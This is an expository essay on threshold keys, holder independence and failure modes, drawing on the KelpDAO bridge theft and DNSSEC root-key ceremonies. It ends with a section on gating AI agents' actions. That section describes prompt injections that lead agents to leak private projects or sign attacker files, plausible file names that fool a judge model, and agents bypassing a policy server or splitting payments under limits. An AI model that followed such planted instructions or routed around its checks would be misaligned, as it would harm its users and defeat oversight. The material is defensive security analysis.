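KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. Its bridge on Ethereum released tokens after a verifier, a service that watches another blockchain, confirmed a matching transfer there. The bridge used LayerZero's messaging system, which lets each application choose its verifiers. Every required verifier and a set number of the optional ones must confirm a message, so a required verifier works like a mandatory share. KelpDAO's bridge had one required verifier, run by LayerZero, and no optional ones.

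On 18 April 2026, thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March, when attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code. They used the developer's login to reach two servers that supplied the verifier with information about another blockchain. They altered the servers to report a transfer that had never happened, while still returning correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier accepted the false report and signed. As far as investigators could tell, nobody stole its signing keys.

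LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, describes the two servers as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. The clusters were also in different regions, which would have helped against a fire or a power cut, but one developer's login could reach both.

LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice to use several verifiers. It later reported that the bridge had required two until its owner changed the setting to one. KelpDAO replied that one verifier was LayerZero's default. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026), KelpDAO cited an analysis that found 47% of about 2,665 active applications had the same setting. In May, LayerZero conceded that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers.

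Either company could have prevented the theft. KelpDAO could have required a second verifier, which would have stopped the false transfer if that verifier had used its own sources. LayerZero could have checked the bridge's settings and refused to act as the only signer, as it now does. LayerZero also recommends requiring several signers to change such settings, because otherwise one stolen key is enough to lower the threshold.

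In its report, LayerZero promises new defaults that require at least three verifiers, all of which must agree. If each is offline 2% of the time, messages will wait 5.9% of the time. Unlike in the election with the lost key, the delayed messages can go through once the missing verifier returns.

### What has to differ between holders

Two holders count as separate only if no single compromise or mistake can take over both. The table lists five things they may have in common.

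| What the holders share | What can reach all of them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A break-in at one company | Ronin's four validators |
| Administrator | Theft of one login | The two servers behind KelpDAO's verifier |
| Software | One bug | Liquid's shared validation code |
| Supplier | One faulty or malicious component | Chainflip's networking library, by its own account |
| Information | One false report | The altered website at Bybit |

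A difference between key holders in one respect doesn't make up for what they share in another. Swiss Post, the postal company that runs an online voting system for Swiss elections, keeps four keys on four machines, each with a different operating system. Benaloh and colleagues note that this protects against a flaw in any one operating system, but the teams in charge all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons that organise the elections hold further keys, which may add independence.

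In most of the elections reviewed, the authorities supplied the trustees with their devices, software and experts. The trustees often just pressed the buttons they were told to press, so they weren't acting as separate validators. A dishonest authority could supply software that leaks the keys, or ask for extra decryptions that the trustees probably wouldn't question.

Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing them with protected enclaves on several machines, preferably from different manufacturers. The enclaves would decrypt whatever the election administrator submitted and keep a log that outsiders could check later. This would make secret misuse much harder, but it works more like an alert than a gate, because the votes would already be readable by the time anyone checked the log.

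Separating the holders can make legitimate requests harder to approve, because different programs sometimes reach different decisions and separate operators take longer to coordinate. A company with a limited budget should first address whatever is most likely to affect all its holders. For each pair of holders, it can check whether a single stolen login, software update or false record would be enough to get approval from both. If so, adding a third holder with the same weakness provides little extra protection.

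### When a holder doesn't answer

A validator may be offline, overloaded or under attack, so the designer has to decide what happens when it doesn't respond. The gate can fail closed, so that the action waits, or fail open, so that it goes ahead. A time limit doesn't avoid this choice, because something has to happen when the time runs out. For example, a rule that lowers the threshold from three to two after a week lets a thief with two shares succeed by keeping the third holder from responding for a week.

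At KelpDAO, the attackers caused the outage themselves. LayerZero's verifier normally queried outside servers as well as the two that the attackers had altered. About an hour before the theft, the attackers flooded the outside servers with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier then relied on the two altered servers alone. LayerZero had intended this fallback to keep the service running during an outage, but it let the attackers choose which servers the verifier used.

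The verifier should have stopped signing when it could no longer compare independent sources. LayerZero now requires agreement between several sources with different providers, hosting and locations. An outage can still delay transfers, but attackers can't use it to get a transfer approved.

A gate that fails open doesn't pass the unplugged-validator test, because the agent can act by disconnecting the validator. Failing open is unacceptable for the 5,000-euro invoice, because paying late does less harm than paying a fraudster money the company may never recover.

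Some safety actions are more dangerous to delay than to take without approval. Suppose the waterworks agent wants to close valve 7 because a tank is about to overflow. If the controller waits for an unavailable validator, the building floods, whereas someone can reopen a valve that the agent closed by mistake. The controller should therefore accept "close" from the agent alone but require approval for "open". This works only if closing is the safe choice. If the valve also supplies fire hydrants, the designer may need a safe intermediate position.

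QuiverCrypto's *Kelp DAO bridge exploit* reports that KelpDAO's emergency signers froze its main contracts 46 minutes after the theft, and that two further attempts then failed, including one to take about $95 million. Waiting for more signatures could have made the freeze too late to stop them.

A company with five holders could let any one of them freeze payments but require three to resume them. With the earlier illustrative figures, the chance that all five are missing when the company needs a freeze is about 1 in 300 million. But the chance that a thief controls at least one of them is 23%, and that thief could keep freezing honest payments. The company could limit the damage by ending a single holder's freeze after a few hours unless others confirm it, and by removing a holder who abuses the power.

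### Always and never

Nuclear weapons have a harder requirement because they must always work when the President orders their use and never work otherwise. This means there must be almost no chance of a lock-out or of unauthorised use. A launch is irreversible, which is a reason to fail closed, but military planners also feared that a delay or a missing code could prevent a response to an attack.

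Readiness and safety conflict in practice. In a review of Eric Schlosser's investigation of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agrees that the perceived need for readily usable weapons overrode concerns about their safety. Blair, a former launch officer, has also said that the Minuteman unlock code was eight zeros until 1977.

If his claim is true, the Air Force dealt with the risk of a missing code by using one that everybody knew. In the illustrative figures, requiring two secret shares gives a 0.25% chance of theft and a 4% chance of lock-out. If everyone knows one of the shares, only the other still matters, so the chance of lock-out halves to 2% but theft becomes 20 times as likely, at 5%. Missile crews had other safeguards, so these figures don't estimate the risk of a launch.

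The Air Force's denial to Congress doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The military wrote only that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, and the Air Force could have set the code without ever using it to enable one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) treats the statement as a denial that such a code ever existed.

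### Emergency routes and how people abuse them

A break-glass path lets someone act without the usual approval in an emergency. The name comes from alarms behind glass, which nobody can use without leaving obvious evidence. The path can reduce the risk of a lockout, but it also gives a thief another way in.

Suppose a company protects its account with a 2-of-3 threshold and gives one administrator an emergency key that works alone. With the earlier figures, the chance of a lock-out falls from 0.12% to 0.002%, but the chance of theft rises from 0.73% to 5.7%, which is higher than with a single key and no threshold. If the emergency route instead requires two of three separate directors, the chance of theft is about 1.4%.

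The aftermath of the KelpDAO theft shows how powerful these routes can be. The thieves moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council, acting together, can change the network's code. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), on 21 April the council added a function that could act as any sender without that sender's private key, used it to move the ether to an address under the network's control, and removed it, all in the same transaction.

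The same nine signatures that can take money back from thieves could also move an innocent user's money, and the user's key would not prevent it. The law firm Travers Smith notes that this power seems to have been part of Arbitrum's design, but that users may not have known about it. It also warns that investigators could trace stolen funds to the wrong person.

An emergency route is safer if it permits only specific actions, such as freezing an account but not paying from it. Its key holders should be separate from the people who normally operate the system, and each use should immediately alert someone outside that group. The permission should also expire automatically. If the permission Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis had expired in December 2021, when Sky Mavis stopped needing it, the thieves would have been one signature short three months later.

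## Creating, refreshing, replacing and recovering shares

A key share can remain usable after it is no longer needed, as Sky Mavis's forgotten permission did. Former holders may still have copies of their shares, and the program that created the key may have kept the whole key.

### Creating a key with and without a dealer

A dealer generates the key, splits it, sends out the shares and deletes the original. In the earlier two-part split, the dealer briefly holds the key, 11, as well as the agent's share, 15, and the validator's share, 13. If the key survives in a log file or a disk backup, anyone who finds it can sign payments without the validator. The agent's own machine is the worst place to run the dealer. Splitting a key the company already uses has the same weakness, because every copy made before the split still works.

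In distributed key generation, the holders create their shares themselves and nobody ever has the whole key. An agent and a validator can do it like this, using the powers of 8 modulo 103 from Feldman's scheme:

1. The agent draws 15 and the validator draws 13. Both keep their numbers secret.
2. The agent calculates 8^15 = 66, and the validator calculates 8^13 = 30. Each sends the other a hash of its result.
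3. Once both hashes have arrived, they exchange the results and compare them with the hashes.
4. Each proves that it knows the secret number behind its result, for example by making a Schnorr signature with it.
5. They multiply 66 by 30 and get 23, which the validator registers with the bank as the public key.

Since 23 is 8^11, the private key is 11, but neither party has calculated it.

Without the hashes and proofs, a hostile agent could wait for the validator's result, 30, and then choose the whole key. If it wanted the private key 6, whose public key is 8^6 = 9 modulo 103, it would send 93 as its own result, because 93 times 30 is also 9 modulo 103. The bank would register 9, and the agent could sign alone. The hashes prevent this by making the agent commit to its result before it sees the validator's. The proofs also prevent it, because with realistically large numbers the agent wouldn't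 know which power of 8 gives 93. Neither protection helps if the agent alone tells the bank which public key to accept.

When there are more holders and a threshold, each holder contributes a random line instead of a single number, as in the example of the threshold-raising flaw.

### Refreshing the shares

A patient thief might copy one share this year and another next year. In 1995, Amir Herzberg and colleagues proposed proactive secret sharing, in which the holders regularly replace their shares without changing the key. They add a random line whose height at x = 0 is zero. For the 2-of-3 split of 11, again modulo 17, that line might be 3x:

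| Holder | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Validator | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Backup | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The agent and the validator now calculate 2·2 − 10 = −6, which is still 11 modulo 17. A thief with the agent's old share, 16, and the validator's new share, 10, gets 2·16 − 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

Each holder contributes a line, here 9x, 4x and 7x, which add up to 20x, or 3x modulo 17. One random contribution is enough to make the sum random, even if the other holders choose badly. The holders can use Feldman's check to confirm that every line starts at zero. If one started at 1, the key would become 12 and the bank would reject every signature.

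The old shares still work with each other, since 16 and 4 still give 11. Refreshing therefore protects the key only if holders erase enough old shares that fewer than k remain. They also have to erase the updates, because a thief who finds the agent's new share, 2, and its update, 3, can subtract to get the old share, 16. Before erasing anything, the holders should make a test signature with the new shares, because they could lose the key if the refresh failed.

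A thief who collects k shares within one period has the key, and later refreshes don't change the key. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of copying any given share in a 2-of-3 split, and the company always removes the thief before the next month. Over a year without refreshes, the chance that the thief gets the key is 3.6%. Monthly refreshes reduce it to 0.36%. Refreshes help much less if the thief stays on a machine, because the thief can then copy each new share as it arrives.

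The invoice gate has a further problem, because a hostile agent won't erase its old share. If the validator's old share, 4, turns up on a discarded disk two years later, the agent can combine it with the 16 it kept. With a single validator, refreshing gives no protection against an agent that gets hold of the validator's share, however old. Refreshing is useful when the agent needs two of three validators, because a thief then has to reach two of them in the same period.

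### Replacing a holder or changing the threshold

When the person who holds the backup share leaves the company, the agent and the validator can refresh their shares without updating the backup. The backup share, 9, then no longer works with the validator's new share, 10. But it still works with the agent's old share, 16, so a hostile agent that kept it could sign with the former employee.

Raising the threshold leaves the same gap. Suppose the company wants a 3-of-5 split. The agent multiplies its old share, 16, by its weight of 2 to get 15, and the validator multiplies 4 by −1 to get 13. These add up to the key, 11, so each party can share its number among the five new holders using a parabola. If the agent uses 15 + 2x + 3x² and the validator uses 13 + 6x + x², the sum is 11 + 8x + 4x², and the holders' new shares are 6, 9, 3, 5 and 15. Any three of them can recover the key, but anyone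 who kept the old 16 and 4 can still recover it with just those two shares.

If the company creates a new key, it doesn't have to trust anyone to erase an old share. Once the bank has registered the new public key and deleted the old one, the old shares are useless. This requires a change at the bank or, on a blockchain, moving all the money to a new address. New shares of the existing key are enough for routine changes between people who trust each other. If somebody leaves on bad terms or a share may have leaked, the company should create a new key.

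Stopping the agent is much easier if the validator's share is mandatory, because the validator can stop signing, as the mediator did in mediated RSA. Nobody has to contact the bank or rely on the agent to delete anything. If the validator also deletes its share, even an intruder on its machine can't restore the agent's powers without recovering the share.

### Recovery and the internet's root key

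Anyone who can rebuild the validator's share can act as the validator, as could the directors who were able to recover the validator's 13. The gate therefore can't be more secure than the process for recovering that share.

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has an unusually well-documented recovery route. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the programs that look up names, can detect forged answers. Resolvers trace these signatures back to one root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers that looks after this key and publishes its rules under the name IANA. The root key signs the keys that the company Verisign uses for day-to-day signing.

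The root key isn't split. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US government consultation, shows a version in which several operators would each have held a share. Today, hardware security modules at sites in California and Virginia hold the whole key. These tamper-resistant devices sign without releasing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate a module. Each site has its own seven, all volunteers who must not be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each officer brings a metal key to the site to open a safe deposit box containing a smart card. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and prints it, so the PIN doesn't restrict who can use a card.

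Seven other volunteers hold the recovery cards. Each card contains a share of a second key, which decrypts backups of the root key. Any five cards are enough, so losing one wouldn't prevent decryption the way it did in the cryptographers' election. With the earlier illustrative figures, a thief has about a 1 in 166,000 chance of getting five cards, and would also need one of the backups, which stay at the two sites. With the same figures, the chance that the holders lose too many cards to recover the key is 0.026%. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the holders must show every year that they still have their cards and bring them in every five years for a test or an update.

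According to the list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, only four of the 21 people who took on these roles in 2010 still have them. Retiring holders are supposed to hand over their card or box key at a final ceremony, but that isn't always possible. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held a recovery card since 2010, died in 2021, and his successor started in 2022. Handing over a card doesn't change the share on it, so a copy would still work. New cards fix this only if they contain new shares and the operator has destroyed every backup that the old shares could decrypt.

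### What happens when the officers can't come

Officers and staff normally meet four times a year to sign the keys for the coming quarter, following a published script in a ceremony broadcast live. On 11 February 2020, the day before one of these ceremonies in California, staff found that a safe wouldn't open. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) mentioned moving the ceremony to the complete replica in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith drilled the safe open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an attendee's account, describes drilling as the manufacturer's recommended method and explains that work expected to take "a few hours" took two days. The ceremony began three days late, which did no harm because February ceremonies prepare signatures for the quarter that starts in April.

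During the pandemic, in March 2020, IANA considered asking officers to send in their box keys or drilling their boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the cards without the officers present would shatter confidence in the arrangement. IANA went ahead, and Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes the plan for 23 April, in which staff stood in for four representatives who had sent their keys. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony covered nine months instead of three because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place. Unlike drilling, asking for the keys let officers refuse, but once staff had signed for nine months, an officer who changed their mind in June could not reverse that by withholding a key.

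IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows drilling the boxes if the officers can't attend, their keys aren't available, and the current signatures would expire before a new date. Staff have to film the drilling. The operator can therefore sign without any officer, so the root key fails the unplugged-validator test. Locks, cameras and rules protect the key against the operator's own staff, making secret misuse difficult but not impossible. Audits matter more in such a system, and IANA (2026) reports that the latest was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions.

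The same procedure lets staff create a temporary root key elsewhere if both sites are unavailable, but resolvers won't all trust it immediately. Those that update automatically trust a new key only after it has appeared for 30 days, signed by the current key. Operators of other resolvers have to install it through a software update or by hand.

### Changing the root key in October 2026

The root key has changed twice since 2010, first in 2018 and again in 2026. A replacement key created in April 2023 never came into use because, according to ICANN, an upgrade to new hardware required a different one. A key is easy to drop as long as no resolver relies on it, so IANA's policy can require staff to treat a new key as compromised, and never use it, if they lose track of even one backup on its way to a site.

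IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates for its replacement, KSK-2024:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Staff generate the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
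| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove the old key from the root zone |

On 15 October, ICANN announced that it had completed that month's key change as planned and was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days, but it mentions two complaints from user forums. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so emails went undelivered. Another user had a router whose firmware contained only the old key. Both systems failed closed, rejecting genuine answers because nobody had updated their record of the key.

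The old key no longer signs anything, but resolvers still trust it. Until they process its revocation in January, a thief with a copy of it could sign false keys for the root zone that resolvers would accept.

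## AI agents whose actions need a second signature

AI coding agents usually log in to other services with credentials already on the developer's computer, such as access tokens and signing keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that most of these credentials work for anyone who has them, from any machine, and for every action they permit.

### What a whole credential allows

Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious report in a public software project contained instructions for AI agents. An agent read the report and published the contents of private projects. The attacker didn't have to steal a password, because the agent's token already gave it access to every project its user could open.

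A narrower token would have limited the damage, but the agent could still have used it without asking anyone.

If a validator in another trust domain holds the key, or a mandatory share of it, the agent has to ask the validator each time it makes a payment. An intruder who copies everything on the agent's machine still can't make a payment without the validator.

But the intruder, or a misleading document, can get the agent to request a signature. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested this with document-signing agents in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*. They kept the signing key in a software emulation of a hardware keystore, a device that signs without revealing its key. They then hid instructions to sign the attacker's file in the material the agents read. With no checks on the requests, 18 of 108 attempts got the attacker a signature. Security engineers call this the confused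 deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none.

### One payment from request to record

Suppose the agent from the invoice example wants to pay the supplier. It makes a tool call, a structured request that a language model writes and another program carries out. In a complete gate, the call goes through six steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment of 5,000 euros to the supplier's account for invoice 12.
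2. The validator writes these fields, a payment number and an expiry time in the fixed format that the bank also uses, and hashes the result.
3. The validator compares the payment with purchase and delivery records that the agent can't change.
4. If they match, the validator signs the hash. If they don't, the agent gets a refusal and no signature.
5. The bank hashes the order itself, checks the signature and the expiry time, confirms that it hasn't seen this payment number before, and pays.
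6. The validator and the bank each record what happened.

The agent may attach an explanation of why the payment is urgent. The validator shouldn't rely on it, because whoever misled the agent may have supplied the explanation too.

The record should include refusals. Twenty refused payments to the same unknown account suggest that something has misled the agent, even though no money has moved. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a server that checks agents' tool calls and keeps a log that includes refusals. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so Kodathala recommends storing the latest hash somewhere else. In Ganesan's design, every signed request carries the latest hash, so each service the agent uses has a copy.

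### Whether the agent can go around the approval

Kodathala's server runs on a separate machine, and the agent can't read or change the server's rules. By default, the server only returns a verdict, which has no effect unless the software running the agent obeys it. Kodathala tested this set-up with two such programs, leaving their built-in tools for files, web access and system commands switched on, and the model used those tools without ever consulting the server. The default set-up is therefore not a gate, because an agent that can bypass the server could still act if the server were unplugged.

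Kodathala offers three remedies. A program can check the agent's settings for overlapping tools, or the company can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the server. The strongest is to keep all passwords on the server, which adds them to a call only after approving it. The agent can still use its built-in tools but has no passwords to use with them.

Sambrook and Sovio keep the key out of the agent's reach. But their keystore signs whatever the checking program passes on, without verifying an approval itself. An intruder who took over the checking program could therefore get any signature. They exclude a compromised operating system from the attacks they consider. The earlier arrangement, in which a TPM verifies the validator's signature on each command, would also withstand that intruder if the validator ran on another machine.

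In Ganesan's design, the service that carries out the action checks the approval. A separate program on the agent's computer holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. A person first signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of key that lets people log in without a password. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. For risky actions, such as publishing a software package, the service also requires the person's signature on a hash of that one action. An agent in full control of a laptop can't produce this signature if the passkey is on the person's phone.

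Routine actions need only the mandate and a signature from the program on the laptop. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that an intruder with administrator rights could defeat the check. Such an intruder could then take any routine action the mandate allows. When a risky action passes its check, the service issues a short-lived access token. Unless the service limits that token to the approved action, the agent could use it for others until it expires.

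Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that the agent attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies a stated rule, and that the effector check this proof instead of requiring another party's approval.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) covers agents that have stopped because of a persistent fault. People then sign both a decision about whether the agent may continue and the evidence they had. Fernandez describes this as a way to hold people accountable, not as access control.

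| Design | Who holds the key | What the design checks | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambrook and Sovio | A hardware keystore | Document hash and fixed limits, then a second model or a person | Attacks on document signing, and delay |
| Kodathala | The checking server, if the company uses that option | The user's identity and role, the details of the call, and the number of calls | Attacks on 15 models, a banking benchmark, and delay |
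| Ganesan | Secure hardware for the agent's keys, and a person's passkey | The mandate, and a person's approval for risky actions | Nothing yet, since no full version exists |
| Gabbay | No approver, so no approval key | A proof that the action satisfies a rule | Nothing yet |
| Wang and colleagues | Offline devices that sign the rules, not each command | Fixed rules for every command | Route planning, without delay |
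| Fernandez | Each person who may sign | Enough valid signatures from different people | Rejection of missing and false signatures |

### Fixed rules as the validator

A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the agent's request is. The simplest rule is to approve only what somebody has already chosen. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, a person can register the hash of a document before the agent reads anything from outside. The keystore then signs only that document. If a developer has reviewed a software change and only wants the agent to submit it, the submission needs no further approval. This method doesn't work if the agent has to write the change, because nobody knows the hash in advance.

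The test used three models told to follow every request. Each model faced 12 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, four times each. Of the 144 attacks, 26 succeeded without protection and none succeeded with it. In a quarter of the trials, the attacker wanted the agent to reveal a key file, which the protected system didn't have. In the rest, somebody had registered the right document's hash beforehand, so any other document would fail the comparison. The test confirms that the code works as intended, but it doesn't estimate how well the rule would work when nobody can specify the right document in advance.

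Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the same idea to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. A company often knows both when it places an order. It could register the 5,000-euro payment then, and the invoice would only trigger it. An emergency repair would still need another kind of approval, because nobody knows its price beforehand.

Kodathala tested more general rules, such as which users may run system commands. Fifteen models faced up to eight attacks each, with five runs per attack. The models made the dangerous call at least once in 44 of 116 cases, and the rules blocked all 44. As Kodathala notes, a rule that forbids a tool will obviously block that tool. The useful finding is that the rules protected all the models equally, even though one model refused every attack and others fell for more than half.

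Such rules can block legitimate actions. In a test on banking tasks, Kodathala allowed payments only to known recipients and ran two models through 20 combinations of task and attack. The rule blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but none of the attacks had succeeded without the rule either. On ordinary tasks without an attack, the models' success rate fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Sending new recipients to a person for approval would avoid that refusal but delay the payment.

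Rules also depend on knowing who is asking. An attacker can write "the finance director has approved this" in a message, and a model may believe it. In Kodathala's design, each user signs every message with a personal key, so the server applies the rules for the actual sender. In a comparison based on nine documented failures of AI agents, the full design blocked all nine and a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. Kodathala built both versions, so the comparison shows what identity adds to this design, not how the design compares with competing products. Identity checks don't help with the fraudulent invoice, because the agent reads it while working for a genuine accountant.

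Wang and colleagues tested their rule checker on route planning, using GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to find paths across grids with blocked squares. On ten random maps of each size, with ten attempts per map, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. With the checker, it succeeded every time. But the checker also gave the model feedback on its errors and let it retry until the next step was legal, so the improvement comes partly from feedback and retries. A checker that only refused illegal moves would not necessarily have got the model to its destination.

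Rules are quick to apply. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, though calling a separate server adds network delay. Sambrook and Sovio's checks and signature took about 10 milliseconds in total with the emulated keystore and 350 with a real TPM. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the agents' sessions timed out while they waited.

### Proving that an action satisfies a rule

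Gabbay's certificates turn a rule into arithmetic. A true statement has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value. "These two numbers are equal" becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose a payment must be for 5,000 euros and go to one of the supplier's two accounts, numbers 31 and 47. The rule becomes

(amount − 5,000)² + (account − 31)² · (account − 47)²

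- For 5,000 euros to account 47, the result is 0 + 256 · 0 = 0, so the payment satisfies the rule.
- For 5,000 euros to account 50, it is 0 + 361 · 9 = 3,249.
- For 5,010 euros to account 47, it is 100 + 256 · 0 = 100.

Squares are never negative, so two errors can't cancel each other out.

The bank could do this small calculation itself, so a certificate is more useful when the rule is long or depends on private records. The agent, or a program working with it, produces a short cryptographic proof that some set of data makes the expression zero. The bank checks the proof against the approved rule and the proposed payment, without having to see the private data or trust the agent.

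If the agent can choose the private data, "some set of data" can include a purchase record it invented to fit the payment. The rule therefore has to require something the agent can't forge, such as a warehouse's signature on the delivery receipt. It also needs a payment number that works only once, since a second identical payment would otherwise satisfy the rule.

Gabbay gives no measurements of how long such proofs take to produce. The certificate doesn't show that the rule is sensible or that the program translating the rule into arithmetic is free of bugs.

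### Another model as the validator

A second model can judge requests that nobody wrote a rule for. Sambrook and Sovio used a small language model as a judge to compare the user's original request with the action the agent was about to take. To protect the judge from instructions hidden in the document, they showed it only a few fields, such as the tool, the file name and the file size.

But the agent chooses the file name, and an attacker can influence that choice. In the tests below, the attacker tried to get the agent to sign a file other than the one the user wanted, and the judge was the only defence.

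| What the user asked for | The attacker's file | Attacks that succeeded without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sign contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Sign documents, without naming one | appendix_b.txt | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judge caught every file with an unrelated name but none with a plausible one. An attacker can easily choose a plausible name, so the first row is weak evidence of how the judge would handle a determined attack. Showing the judge the document might help it notice the difference, but would also let the document's author give the judge instructions.

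A filter for harmful content did little better in Kodathala's tests, flagging four of the eight attacks. Such a filter checks for harmful text, but the attacks were ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them.

Sambrook and Sovio therefore let the judge stop a request, but a request it approves still needs either a registered hash or a person's approval. This is a sensible use of an unreliable validator, because its mistakes can cause delay but can't let an attack through. The judge added about a second to each request. When 20 agents shared one judge, each request took 24 seconds on average, which wouldn't matter to a supplier waiting for a payment but would slow down a program that signs constantly.

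### A person as the validator

A person can notice things that neither a rule nor a file name reveals, such as that the company has never bought from this supplier, but people also get tired. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each request needs 100 minutes. At two seconds each, the reviewer finishes in under seven minutes but can't have compared any account numbers. Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them.

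None of the papers compared here measures how often people approve harmful requests from agents. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, nobody answered the attack requests that reached the human step, and they counted each one as blocked when it expired. Their program approved legitimate requests automatically, so the tests simulated a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Their finding that no attack succeeded without a registered hash shows that the requests reached the human step, but not what a person would have done with them. Ganesan's design shows reviewers exactly what they are signing, but Ganesan says only user studies can show whether people would read it carefully.

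Fernandez tested k-of-n approval in seven situations, with 1,000 simulated decisions in each. The program accepted every decision with enough genuine signatures and rejected every decision with too few signatures, a forged signature, or the same person's signature counted twice. The tests show that somebody with one key can't pass for two people, which is worth checking in any threshold system, but they don't show whether the signers made good decisions.

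In another of Fernandez's experiments, a program stood in for the person and signed 1,800 decisions about stopped agents. With one setting, it let the agent continue every time, while with a stricter setting it let the agent continue 1,037 times, refused 727 times and ordered a recalibration 36 times. Every signature was valid under both settings, although at least one setting must have been wrong hundreds of times.

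The best protection against approval fatigue is to ask people less often. Fixed rules can approve payments that match a registered order, so a person reviews only the exceptions, such as a new supplier or a changed account number. If that leaves five requests a day, the reviewer has time to phone the supplier. But the company then depends on the rules to identify exceptions, and an attacker will try to make a fraudulent payment look routine.

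### Actions that need no signature, and small steps that add up

A signature requirement covers only actions that some system blocks unless they are signed. For example, an agent can delete files on its own machine without the validator's key. Ganesan's records treat local file changes separately for this reason. These changes involve no credential, so the only evidence of them comes from the software that runs the agent.

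Sambrook and Sovio warn of another way around the checks in their own design. Developers' ordinary tools can also use a key in the keystore, and they bypass all the checks. If the agent can run commands on the computer with these tools, and the tools use the same key as the agent, it can get signatures through them. The developer and the agent therefore need separate keys.

Even when a validator must approve every call, calls that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful result. Suppose the validator can approve payments under 1,000 euros without a person's approval. An agent that follows a fraudster's instructions can send five payments of 990 euros instead of one of 4,950. A daily limit would only slow the theft, as it would have at Liquid. The validator also has to count payments across all the company's agents, or two agents could spend twice the limit.

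Some rule checkers can't keep a running total. Wang and colleagues restrict their rules to calculations that don't change stored data, which makes the rules easier to test exhaustively. Such a rule can compare a steering command with the car's current speed, but it can't take earlier payments into account unless another trusted program supplies their total.

Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. An agent with permission to read the customer list and to email suppliers can leak the list by doing one after the other, although each call looks normal. A rule could require approval for outside emails once the agent has read the list, but somebody has to think of that combination beforehand. With 20 permitted tools, there are 400 sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three.

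Sambrook and Sovio use a rule of this kind. Once the agent has fetched a web page, every signature in that session needs a person's approval. They point out that an agent could evade the rule by saving the page as a file and reading it back, because files don't carry the warning. Their prototype prevents this by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but a coding agent could hardly do without one.

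A person or a second model could review the sequence of calls and notice a pattern that no rule covers. But a model that reads the agent's whole history may also read the attacker's instructions.
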